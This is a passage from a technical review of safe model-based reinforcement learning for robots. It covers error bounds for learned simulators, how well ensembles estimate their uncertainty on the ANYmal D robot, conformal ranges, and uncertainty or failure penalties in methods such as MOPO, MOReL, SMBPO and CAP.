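Averaging the simulator's error over the states the policy visits is an improvement, because errors in states it never reaches no longer count. An engineer can list the visited states by running the simulator. But measuring the error there requires knowing what the real robot would do in those states, and the recordings may not include them. Collecting the missing data might mean putting the robot into the situations that the simulator was supposed to keep it out of. Every policy update also changes the states where the error must be measured.

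A third version of the bound uses the model's average error over the recorded data, which an engineer can at least estimate. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, this bound has a second term that grows as the new policy differs more from the one that collected the data. The guarantee therefore weakens as training changes the policy.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose training the model as a game against an adversary. The adversary looks for the policy whose return the model predicts least accurately, and the model learns to reduce that error. They prove that finding this policy is a reinforcement learning problem whose reward measures the model's one-step error. In their experiments, the method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

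That would shrink the bound by a similar factor at best, but a δ of 0.01 is about a hundred times too large for a tolerance of 1 over an effective horizon of a hundred steps. The method also needs real transitions from the adversary's policies. On a robot, collecting them could mean running policies chosen because the model's predictions for them are wrong.

### When the smallest misprediction counts as total error

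Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two predictions are. Suppose a robot that moves without randomness will tilt to 10.01 degrees, and the model predicts exactly 10 degrees. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so the distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted that the robot would be upside down. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives the example of a system that moves by a fixed amount in a random direction. If the model gets the size of the move even slightly wrong, the total variation distance is 1.

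Some randomness helps, but the bound can still be near its maximum. Suppose the model and reality both give a bell curve with the same spread for each measurement. If the model's mean is off by a tenth of the spread, the distance for a single measurement is about 0.04. If the mean is off by that much in all 45 numbers that describe ANYmal D, and their noise is independent, the distance is about 0.26. With γ = 0.99, the tight bound is then 96 out of a possible 100. Errors in measurements that don't affect safety add as much to the distance as any others.

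The usual alternative is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Without randomness, it is just the distance between the predicted and true states, so in the example it would be 0.01 degrees. Asadi and colleagues derive a value bound from it, which takes the following form for costs:

$$\big|V(s)-\hat V(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,L_c\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}.$$

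Here ε is the largest one-step error, now measured as a distance. L is the factor from the bound on error growth, the most by which one step under the policy can multiply the distance between two states. It can be taken from either the model or the real system, whichever value is smaller. L_c is the most the cost can change per unit of distance. The formula comes from multiplying the growth bound by L_c and summing the discounted results, and it requires γL to be below 1.

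Suppose the one-step error is 0.01 radians of tilt, the cost rises by at most 1 per radian, and γ = 0.99. If the policy steadies the robot so that L is 0.9, the bound is about 9. If L is 1, the bound is 99, and if L is 1.05, there is no bound. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a similar result for systems without randomness, and its bound has an extra factor for how sharply the policy's actions change with the state.

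A distance-based guarantee depends heavily on smoothness, which contact disrupts in both the dynamics and the cost. The abrupt change at touchdown makes L very large, and a collision cost that jumps from 0 to 1 has no finite L_c. An engineer can fix the second problem with a cost that rises linearly from 0 at 10 centimetres from the wall to 1 on contact, which gives an L_c of 10 per metre. This assigns a positive cost to some safe driving, but every collision still gets the full cost of 1.

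*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) combines the distance-based measure with an average over the policy's own simulated visits. Its bound assumes that the long-run cost return changes smoothly with the state, which may not hold at the edge of safety. For example, a vehicle that stops a millimetre from a wall has a cost return of 0, while one that ends up pressed against it could have a cost return near 100. *SPiDR* also acknowledges that nobody can know the bound's smoothness constant or model error in advance, and that estimating them requires data from the real system.

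### Tightening the cost limit

Training for reward tends to push a policy's cost up to the limit, so even a small underestimate of that cost can make the policy unsafe. In an example from As and colleagues, the most rewarding action leads to a permanently costly state with probability 0.5 + ε in the simulator and 0.5 + 2ε in reality. The limit equals the simulated cost, so the policy violates it in reality for any ε above zero. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the policy's cost return is 50.5 in the simulator and 51.5 in reality.

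If the real cost return can exceed the simulated one by at most B, an engineer can leave a margin by training with a limit of ℓ − B instead of the real limit ℓ. Any policy that meets the tighter limit in the model also meets ℓ in reality. Tangri and Calliess prove a version of this result, in which the real cost return is below the real limit by at least the margin minus the bound on the gap between real and simulated returns, apart from a small term for cutting runs short. They use it to estimate how much real data their safety test will need, but the test does not depend on the bound.

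The table above shows when tightening is possible. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 9, so a real limit of 10 becomes a limit of 1 in the model. With δ = 0.01, the bound is about 50, and any real limit below that would require a negative cost in the model. Tightening to meet a real limit of 1 requires a δ of about 0.0001 or less.

A tighter limit usually reduces reward. In the case with a limit of 10, the owner would accept a cost return of 10, but the policy is allowed only 1 in the model. If the model is accurate, the real cost return will also be about 1, and the robot will have moved more slowly or taken longer routes for no benefit. Model error can also reduce reward when there is no cost limit. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound.

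As and colleagues tested tightening on a real remote-controlled car. They used a physics simulator with varied parameters rather than a learned simulator, but the method would be the same. Training policies with tighter simulated limits of 7.5 and 0 reduced the cost on the real car, but the policies still exceeded the real limit, even when the simulated limit was 0.

They give two difficulties with the method. The first is that training algorithms struggle when the allowed cost is zero, and theirs did not find a policy that met the constraint. This result doesn't contradict the theory, which applies only to policies that meet the tighter limit in the model. The second, which would remain even with a better algorithm, is that lowering the limit by a fixed amount has the same effect as assuming the model is equally wrong everywhere. The policy therefore has to be overly cautious even in states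 where the model is accurate.

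## Can the model tell where it is wrong?

If a dynamics model estimated its own error, a policy could be cautious only where that estimate was high. Neural networks can produce such estimates, but RWM-U's were far too small, and another model's fell when the floor became slippery.

### Randomness and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, and more data does not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data.

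To capture randomness, the network puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each measurement. If y is the recorded value, the usual training loss (the negative log-likelihood of a bell curve) is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma .$$

The first term is large when σ is too small for the error, and the second grows with σ. The average of their sum is smallest when σ² equals the mean squared error, so σ settles at the typical size of the scatter.

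To capture ignorance, engineers train an *ensemble* of M models that differ in their random starting weights and often in the order of their data. Where recordings are plentiful, all the models have to fit them and so end up agreeing. Where recordings are scarce, nothing forces them to agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure of *ensemble disagreement*, the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean:

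$$u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat f_m(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \bar f=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat f_m .$$

RWM-U's code uses the standard deviation across its five heads instead of this variance.

The two estimates can differ widely. For the number that shrinks by a tenth at each step and then gets a random kick, five well-trained models would all predict nearly the same mean and the same large σ. Their disagreement would be close to zero, even though none of them can predict the next value precisely.

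### Ranking errors and sizing them

Suppose a model's errors on three predictions are 1, 2 and 3 degrees, and its estimated uncertainties are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 degrees. The uncertainties rank the predictions correctly by error, but each is only a tenth of the actual error.

Uncertainty estimates that rank predictions correctly are enough for deciding which simulated runs to discard or where to collect more data, but setting a safety margin also requires estimates of the right size. If a vehicle's predicted path passes 20 centimetres from a wall, it matters whether the prediction could be off by 3 centimetres or by 30. A reward penalty for disagreement, as in RWM-U, requires estimates that are right up to a constant factor. The penalty's weight can correct an uncertainty that is always ten times too small, but not one that is eight times too small at one step and thirty times too small at another.

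Rank correlation measures the first property. It is 1 if the uncertainties and the errors are in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. *Coverage*, the share of true outcomes that fall inside a stated range, measures the second. If errors follow a bell curve and σ is correct, 68% of them are smaller than σ and 95% are smaller than 2σ.

### RWM-U ranks its errors well

Li and colleagues plotted RWM-U's disagreement against its prediction error on ANYmal D and found that the disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", but they gave no correlation figure. Singh measured the rank correlation for their released model, using twenty separate 400-step stretches of the public recordings, and found that it was 0.90 over the first 100 predicted steps.

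Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because error and disagreement both tend to grow during a rollout, so a step counter would also correlate with error. Disagreement tracked error better than the counter at every forecast length from 8 steps up. In a further test on 70 shorter stretches, disagreement had a linear correlation with error of 0.68 over 100 steps, compared with 0.40 for the size of the model's own predicted movement, which needs no extra computation.

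Disagreement is better at identifying bad rollouts than bad moments within a rollout. When Singh removed both the differences between rollouts and the average growth over time, the linear correlation between disagreement and error over 100 steps was 0.39. Over 8 and 32 steps, the data were insufficient to establish any such correlation. This matters for a penalty applied at each step, because the penalty is meant to discourage the particular actions that led to unfamiliar states.

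### The stated range is far too narrow

Over the same 100 steps, only 4.6% of RWM-U's errors fell within one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, and the average error was 33 times that standard deviation. If the errors were normally distributed with the standard deviation the ensemble predicted, these figures would be 68% and 0.8 times.

Errors that build up over the rollout explain only part of this. At the first step, when the model has just received true measurements, coverage was only 16% and the average error was 8.3 times the disagreement. A few bad channels do not explain the shortfall, because it was spread fairly evenly over the 45 measurements. Singh's own ensembles did better on episodes they had not trained on, with 36% coverage at the first step and 8% over 100 steps, but their ranges were still much too narrow.

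One cause is that RWM-U's five heads share a trunk, the recurrent network that processes the history. If the trunk discards a sign that a foot is slipping, no head can recover it, and all five will predict as if the foot had not slipped. Singh tested this by training five separate models. Over 100 steps, their average error was 5.2 times their disagreement, compared with 10.5 times for heads on a shared trunk. Most of the improvement came from greater disagreement and the rest from better predictions. The separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a trunk.

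A second cause is the way the rollout combines the heads' predictions. Li and colleagues say that RWM-U's uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons", but the released evaluation code feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head, which erases their differences at each step. For example, two heads might wrongly predict a steady drift in the robot's tilt, one of 0.01 degrees per step and the other of 0.03, when the robot in fact stays level. If both continue from their average, the prediction is off by 2 degrees after 100 steps, but the heads differ by only 0.02 degrees. If each continues from its own predictions, they end up at 1 and 3 degrees, and the 2-degree gap is a reasonable indication of the error.

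Singh found that separate rollouts helped every ensemble:

| Ensemble | Coverage over 100 steps, all members fed the average | Coverage, each member fed its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Released RWM-U model | 4.6% | 33% |
| Singh's ensembles with a shared trunk | 8% | 46% |
| Singh's five separate models | 15% | 60% |
| Correctly sized bell curve | 68% | 68% |

The second and third rows are based on only four stretches from two episodes. Over all ten episodes, separate rollouts gave 42% coverage with a shared trunk and 48% with three separate models.

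In the released code for policy training, each simulated robot follows the predictions of a single ensemble member, a setup Singh did not test. The heads still start each step from one shared history, so their disagreement probably does not build up over time here either. But the penalty applies to one step at a time, so the shortfall at the first step matters more.

Better ensembles would not remove all of that shortfall. Members with the same design can share an error because the design cannot represent the true dynamics or because the input omits relevant information. The spread of their predictions reflects how much the fitted weights could vary, not the error they share.

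### Why the predicted variance shrinks to zero

Each head in RWM-U also puts out its own σ, which is meant to capture randomness. In the released model it was 1,827 times smaller than the average error at the first step. Singh traced this to the loss in the code, which is not the likelihood loss given above. The code draws a random sample from the predicted bell curve and squares its distance from the recorded value. Write the sample as μ + σz, where z is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss is then

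$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma z-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+2\sigma(\mu-y)\,\mathbb{E}[z]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

The middle term vanishes because z averages zero. For any mean, the loss is smallest at σ = 0, since any spread moves the sample further from the target on average. The likelihood loss stops σ from shrinking to zero by dividing the squared error by σ².

Li and colleagues took the low variance as a sign that the environment had little randomness. Singh checked this with artificial data in which the true noise varied 25-fold across the inputs. With the implemented loss, σ was about 22 times too small and almost constant. With the likelihood loss, σ was about right overall but reproduced only a small part of the variation.

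This fault does not explain the 4.6% coverage, because disagreement comes from the heads' means and RWM-U's penalty does not use σ. Five separate models trained with the likelihood loss had no better disagreement than five trained with the original loss. The fault also seems rare. Singh found ten public code repositories with the same kind of variance output, and only one offered this loss, as an option.

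### Rescaling the disagreement

An engineer can correct an uncertainty estimate that is consistently too small by scaling it up. Singh fitted multipliers for the released model on nine of the ten episodes and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every episode. One version used a single multiplier, fitted at the first step, and the other used a separate multiplier for each forecast length.

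| Forecast length | No multiplier | One multiplier | One per length | One per length, two-sigma range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 16% | 69% | 69% | 86% |
| 8 steps | 10% | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| 100 steps | 4.6% | 26% | 68% | 84% |
| 368 steps | 3.6% | 21% | 68% | 84% |
| Target | 68% | 68% | 68% | 95% |

The single multiplier fails on long rollouts because the error grows much faster than the disagreement. The separate multipliers, which rise from about 6.5 at one step to about 30 at 100 steps, fix the one-sigma range but not the two-sigma range. About one error in six still falls outside the two-sigma range, when only one in twenty should. Large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, and a safety margin has to cover them.

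The released model may also have trained on these episodes. For Singh's own models, tested on episodes outside their training data, the corrected coverage over 100 steps averaged 67%. But only 72 of 180 individual tests came within ten points of the target, and the others included large misses both above and below it. Multipliers fitted to one model also failed on another, so an engineer would have to refit them after every retraining.

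Singh trained no policy, so the study does not measure how much the undersized disagreement reduces safety. Because the ranking is good, a well-chosen penalty weight may correct much of the problem.

*Back to the Future* (2026) tests a network that predicts where simulated dominoes come to rest. The network's 90% range contained 88% of outcomes and its 95% range contained 91%, but its 50% range contained only 34%. Checking coverage at only one level can therefore miss errors at other levels.

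### When every member makes the same mistake

Disagreement between the networks depends on how familiar the input is, so it may not reveal a change in the machine that leaves its inputs looking familiar. For example, five networks trained on data from new brakes will still agree on a deceleration of 6 m/s² after the brakes have worn and the vehicle slows at only 5 m/s².

Statisticians distinguish a change in the inputs (*covariate shift*) from a change in what follows from them (*concept shift*). Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested both on a model that predicts compressed camera images of a simulated pusher moving a block. They trained three predictors and compared 200 pairs of runs that were identical until one of them changed partway through. The figures below are ratios to the unchanged run:

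| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | – | 1.13 |

The error nearly tripled on the slippery floor, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. The lighting change, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement the most.

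The model received enough information to detect the slippery floor, since a simple classifier could often tell from the same three successive images that the floor had changed. To test whether the predictors used the block's motion, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the latest one. This changed the prediction error by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor. The training data contained only one level of friction, and the block moved only when pushed, so the latest image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. Because training didn't require the predictors to learn how the block slides, they had no learned estimates of sliding that could differ from one another.

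Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help if its members ignore the same evidence. Training on several levels of friction would probably help with friction, but it might not help with other changes, such as a heavier load or a worn gripper. RWM-U's 32 steps of history may contain signs of the floor's friction, but if all its training recordings come from similar floors, using those signs would do little to reduce its training error.

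The experiment is limited evidence about RWM-U because it covers one task and an image-based model, and the three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model. Khan and Šiljak do not claim that ensembles fail on low-dimensional physical states. Their ensemble was also worse at ranking ordinary errors. When they compared rollouts at the same step, the rank correlation fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15. Singh made a similar comparison for RWM-U over 368 steps and found an average linear correlation of 0.74.

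Disagreement can also fall during a rollout because the model drifts back to familiar states. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in Dreamer-type models, which predict a latent state learned from images. On four simulated tasks, they started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states. Disagreement began high and soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts drifted towards behaviour that was well represented in the recorded data, but the real system was not behaving that way. Since much of that behaviour earned high rewards, the models also overestimated the reward.

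For comparison, Berger and colleagues ran an ensemble that predicts physical states directly. In their example, its rollout became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, which at least gives a warning. RWM-U also predicts physical states, but it has a recurrent memory and learns to damp its errors by training on its own rollouts, so it could share some of the Dreamer models' behaviour. Khan and Šiljak looked for the same effect in their model and did not find it, so not all latent models show it.

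### Ranges with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* turns any uncertainty estimate into a range with guaranteed coverage, without assuming a bell curve. An engineer sets aside *n* recorded episodes that the model has not trained on. For each one, the engineer runs the model and notes the largest ratio of error to stated uncertainty anywhere in the rollout. For a coverage of 1−α, the multiplier is the *k*-th smallest of these ratios, where

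$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new episode comes from the same conditions, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the *k*-th is therefore at least 1−α, and the whole rollout then stays inside the range.

The method works even with a poor model, but the ranges will be wide. It also needs many episodes to guarantee high coverage. Nine episodes can guarantee at most 90%, and the multiplier is then the largest ratio seen. A guarantee of 95% takes 19 episodes, 99% takes 99, and 99.9% takes 999. Time steps do not count as separate examples, because errors within an episode are related. Even at 99.9%, a range that covers two-second rollouts could fail about once every 33 minutes of walking, though such a failure does not necessarily mean a fall.

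The guarantee is also an average over episodes. If the robot stumbles in 4% of them, a 95% range could miss the true value in every stumble and still meet its target.

The most important condition is that the new episodes are *exchangeable* with the calibration episodes, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. A change of floor breaks this condition, and so does training a policy. The calibration episodes come from whatever policy controlled the robot during recording. The new policy visits different states and was selected partly because the model's errors favour it, so its ratios are likely to be larger than those in the recordings. Calibrating on new episodes recorded with the finished policy would restore the guarantee for that policy, until someone trains it further or the robot changes.

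Calibrating on more varied data gives some protection but makes the ranges larger. *ELLIPSE* (2026) shows this for a network that predicts a robot's future waypoints instead of its dynamics. One version, calibrated only on clean demonstrations, had the smallest ranges and the worst coverage of the methods compared. Calibrating it on altered demonstrations improved coverage considerably but made the ranges much larger.

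*Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (2026) applies such ranges to the velocity errors of a learned model of a legged robot. It uses them instead of a bell curve because one sufficiently wide range can remain valid for both training and test errors. According to the paper, the ranges may become wider than necessary if the training data poorly represent the conditions of use. A policy that relies on them would then keep further from walls and walk more slowly than it needs to.

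## Do penalties for uncertainty and danger make the trained policy safer?

Penalties have made trained policies safer in most published tests. Their main weakness is that someone has to choose how heavy the penalty should be, which so far has usually meant testing policies on the real system, including some that fail. An older precaution is to keep the simulated runs short, which requires no uncertainty estimate.

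### Short rollouts from recorded states

MBPO (model-based policy optimization) starts each rollout from a recorded state and stops it after *k* steps, so errors have little time to compound. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bound how far the real return can fall below the return estimated this way. With rewards of at most 1 per step, their bound simplifies to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big[\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\varepsilon_m\Big].$$

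Here ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the actions of the new policy and those of the old policy, which made the recordings, and ε_m is the model's average error on the states the new policy visits. The first term shrinks as rollouts get longer, because they start from the old policy's states and a longer rollout reaches more of the states the new policy visits. The second term grows because each extra step adds model error.

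Going from *k* to *k*+1 steps changes the bracket by ε_m − γᵏε_π, so even a single step helps only if the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy. If the error is half as large as the change and γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps. The bound is only a rough guide, because with ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05 it allows a gap of about 1,700 at that length, even though no return can exceed 100.

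The model's error on states the new policy visits is usually unknown. Janner and colleagues first replaced it with a worst-case estimate, the error on the old states plus 2ε_π, and found that the best rollout length was always zero, which means not using the model. They then measured how the error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly than the worst case, especially for models trained on more data, and they used this result to justify short rollouts.

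In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, rollouts that lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Predicted and actual returns on Hopper were closely correlated, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the return. Short rollouts therefore seem to give a policy less opportunity to exploit the model.

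But fifteen steps is only 0.3 seconds at fifty steps a second, and the vehicle in the braking example needs two seconds to stop from 10 m/s. To cover the time after a rollout ends, MBPO uses a value function, a network that estimates the return from a given state onwards. A later crash affects training only if the value function accounts for it. MBPO can learn to do this from real crashes because it keeps collecting real data, but a method with a fixed dataset cannot. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed rollout length with one that depends on the model's uncertainty, to keep rollouts where the model is reliable.

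### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) lets rollouts enter uncertain states but lowers the reward there. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for the real return of any policy:

$$J(\pi)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r_t-\gamma\,G(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],\qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')].$$

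𝔼̂ is the average over rollouts in the model, and V is the policy's real return from a state. G measures how much the model overestimates the value of the next state, so subtracting it at every step fully corrects the model's estimate of the policy's return.

Nobody knows G, because it depends on the real dynamics. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, G is at most the model's total variation error divided by 1−γ, as in the simulation lemma. Suppose an estimate u(s, a) is never smaller than that error. Then

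$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r_t-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The penalized return in the model is therefore a lower bound on the real return. This holds for every policy, including the one that training selects for its high score. A policy that relies on the model's errors has to go where u is large, and the penalty there cancels whatever it gains from them.

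Yu and colleagues also bound how much return this caution can lose. The trained policy's real return is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the discounted sum of u along π's simulated path. The policy that made the recordings stays where u is small, so the trained policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

The proof requires a very heavy penalty. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, which is almost all of it. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ, and they estimate the error u as the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts. They state that this estimate has no guarantee. It would not work in the released RWM-U model, whose predicted standard deviations had shrunk almost to zero. RWM-U instead uses ensemble disagreement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as the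 typical choice for such methods.

If the uncertainty estimate u is too small in some states, the lower bound no longer holds, and training will favour those states. For example, if five networks agree on the wrong braking force, the penalty is zero whatever the penalty weight λ, and the policy still brakes too late. Raising λ only makes the policy avoid states where the networks disagree, even though their predictions there may be nearly right.

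Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve datasets from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. MOPO beat MBPO, which has no penalty for uncertainty, on eleven of them. On the other, a dataset from the Hopper robot that included expert control, MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and imitating the recordings scored 112. These scores measure reward, not safety, although the Hopper stops earning reward when it falls.

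### Ending the run in unknown states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. It classifies every combination of state and action as known or unknown. When a rollout reaches an unknown combination, the simulated robot moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every further step.

A policy's return in this altered model provably exceeds its real return by no more than a bound that depends on the model's error in the known region and on any mismatch in starting states. The return in the altered model can be far below the real return if the policy soon enters the unknown region. This bound is loose, like the simulation lemma's. With γ = 0.99 and a known-region error of 0.01, it is 198 times the largest reward, while all possible returns span only 200 times that reward.

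In practice, a combination counts as unknown if the largest disagreement between any two of four networks exceeds a threshold that the engineer has to tune. Like MOPO, this method cannot detect errors that the networks share. But in the tests that Kidambi and colleagues plotted, the return in the altered model never rose much above the real one. Without the cutoff, several policies got worse after a few hundred updates.

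On the twelve datasets that Yu and colleagues used, MOReL's average score was 64 and MOPO's was 37. MOReL did better on all eight datasets from Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, while MOPO did better on all four from HalfCheetah, a running robot. A run ends when the robot falls in Hopper and Walker2d but not in HalfCheetah, so MOReL's hard stop may suit tasks where one mistake ends the run. The two methods also train the policy differently, which could explain the pattern equally well.

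Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. Some methods still use a cutoff. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, ends the run and sets the reward to zero from then on. This deters the policy only if continuing would earn more than zero. A robot that expects to lose points for tilting and jerky movement would gain by entering an unknown state and ending the run.

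### How heavy should the penalty be?

Li and colleagues tried several penalty weights for RWM-U, using recordings of an ANYmal D robot walking under an expert policy, and tested the resulting policies on the true dynamics. With a weight of 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed in the test, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With a weight of 1.0, reward in the model rose steadily and the robot walked. With 2.0 or more, it often stood still or made only small, ineffective movements.

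The usable range of penalty weights is therefore narrow, since doubling the weight from 1.0 gave a robot that barely moves and halving it gave one that falls. Choosing the weight by reward in the model would have led to the wrong choice, because policies with too small a penalty scored high there. Testing on the true dynamics showed that 1.0 was the right weight. Without a physics simulator, an engineer would have to repeat this search on the robot, and some of the candidate policies would make it fall.

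The penalty weight of 1.0 doesn't carry over to other models. Five separate networks disagree more than RWM-U's five heads, so the same weight would give a heavier penalty. Li and colleagues list tuning the weight among the method's limitations and say it may depend on the task.

Removing the penalty led to collisions and falls in two simulated walking tasks. In a simulated robot-arm task, removing it mattered less when the recordings covered enough of the possible motion.

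### Making failure cost more than it can earn

An uncertainty penalty doesn't distinguish a dangerous state from a harmless but unfamiliar one. It also doesn't stop the policy from accepting a danger that the model predicts correctly, if the reward for speed outweighs the points lost in a collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how large the penalty for a failure has to be so that no reward can make up for it.

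SMBPO extends MBPO by applying a penalty of C at every step, forever, once a *violation* occurs, such as hitting the wall. C is large enough to also make *irrecoverable* states unattractive, meaning states from which every sequence of actions leads to a violation. For example, a vehicle heading for the wall at 10 m/s from 9 metres away is in an irrecoverable state because it needs 10 metres to stop. The engineer only has to specify the violations, not the irrecoverable states.

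Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps. A policy that enters one earns at most 1 per step for H steps and then loses C per step, while a policy that stays safe earns at least 0. Staying safe is better if

$$\frac{(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}<0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C>\frac{1}{\gamma^H}-1 .$$

With γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. The H = 100 case applies to the vehicle at 10 m/s, because it could brake for almost 100 steps before hitting the wall. A truck or ship that takes much longer to stop would need a far larger penalty, and the model would have to predict correctly over that whole time.

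This argument assumes a perfect model without randomness. For an imperfect model, Thomas and colleagues predict a set of possible next states and judge each action by the worst of them. They prove that the policy acts safely wherever some action still looks good enough in the worst case. The proof requires the set to contain the true next state every time, and the five networks that agree on the wrong braking force would not meet that requirement.

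The algorithm they tested averages over the networks instead, so the proof doesn't cover it. They made this change because the worst case was probably too cautious and hurt exploration. On four simulated robots, SMBPO earned similar or better rewards than safe-training methods without a dynamics model, with a fraction of their violations. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning. Violations still occurred, and some are to be expected because the method starts by collecting data with random actions.

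### A margin that grows after violations

Subtracting uncertainty from the reward gives a lower bound on the real reward return. Adding it to the safety cost gives, by the same derivation, an upper bound on the real cost return. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called CAP. A policy then has to satisfy

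$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(c_t+\kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le \ell .$$

Unlike tightening the cost limit, adding the uncertainty u to the cost creates a margin only where the model is uncertain and leaves the policy free to move quickly where the model is accurate. The policy also cannot offset u with extra reward, because u is part of the cost.

For a system with a finite number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that a u calculated from how often each state-action pair appears in the data keeps every policy safe throughout training with high probability. But that u is so large that there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint. Their test problem is a grid of 64 squares, and the data contains 15,000 moves by the end of the 30 rounds of training. If there are four possible moves per square, that is about 59 per pair. For a 95% guarantee, the formula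 then gives a u of about 1.35, more than the total variation error of 1 that a completely wrong model would have.

CAP therefore uses a smaller u and adjusts its weight κ after each real episode:

$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_C-\ell)\big).$$

The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. If the measured cost is above the limit, κ rises and the next policy is more cautious; otherwise κ falls. This replaces Li and colleagues' manual search over weights, but κ rises only after the real system has exceeded its limit.

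CAP had no violations in 100 random versions of the grid problem. The two harder tasks were HalfCheetah with a speed limit and a racing game, played from images, in which the wheels must never skid. The table gives the number of training episodes that went over the limit. The other three methods use no dynamics model, and PPO also ignores the limit.

| Method | HalfCheetah, episodes over the limit | HalfCheetah, final reward | Racing, episodes over the limit | Racing, final reward |
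|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 1.7 of 100 | 1,456 | 93 of 200 | 22 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 108 of 1,000 | 1,437 | 101 of 1,000 | −3 |
| FOCOPS | 203 of 1,000 | 1,591 | 581 of 1,000 | 23 |
| PPO | 378 of 1,000 | 2,791 | 975 of 1,000 | 33 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP reached about the same reward as the two other safe-training methods with a far lower violation rate. The other methods had no violations in their first 100 episodes, but only because the robot had not yet learned to run. In the racing game, PPO-Lagrangian had a lower violation rate than CAP, but it had hardly learned to drive and scored lower than random actions.

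Even the best of these rates is well above zero. A walking robot that broke its limit in 1.7% of twenty-second runs would do so about once every twenty minutes. In the racing game, the CAP policy still skidded in almost half of its episodes. The cost limit there was zero, so J_C − ℓ was never negative and κ could only rise, but the final policy's average cost was 0.4.

These counts come from training, when the model is still improving, so they don't measure how safe a finished policy is. For the two harder tasks, CAP also used the model to plan each action instead of training a policy in it. Fixed weights again did badly. The system broke the limit with small weights and often failed to learn the task at all with the largest.

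### Tests on real robots

SPiDR, by As and colleagues, also adds uncertainty to the cost, and it has the best hardware evidence of these methods. It uses physics simulators with varied parameters, such as friction, instead of learned networks. At each step, it predicts the next state under several settings of the parameters, sums the variances of the predictions, and adds a multiple of the total to the policy's cost.

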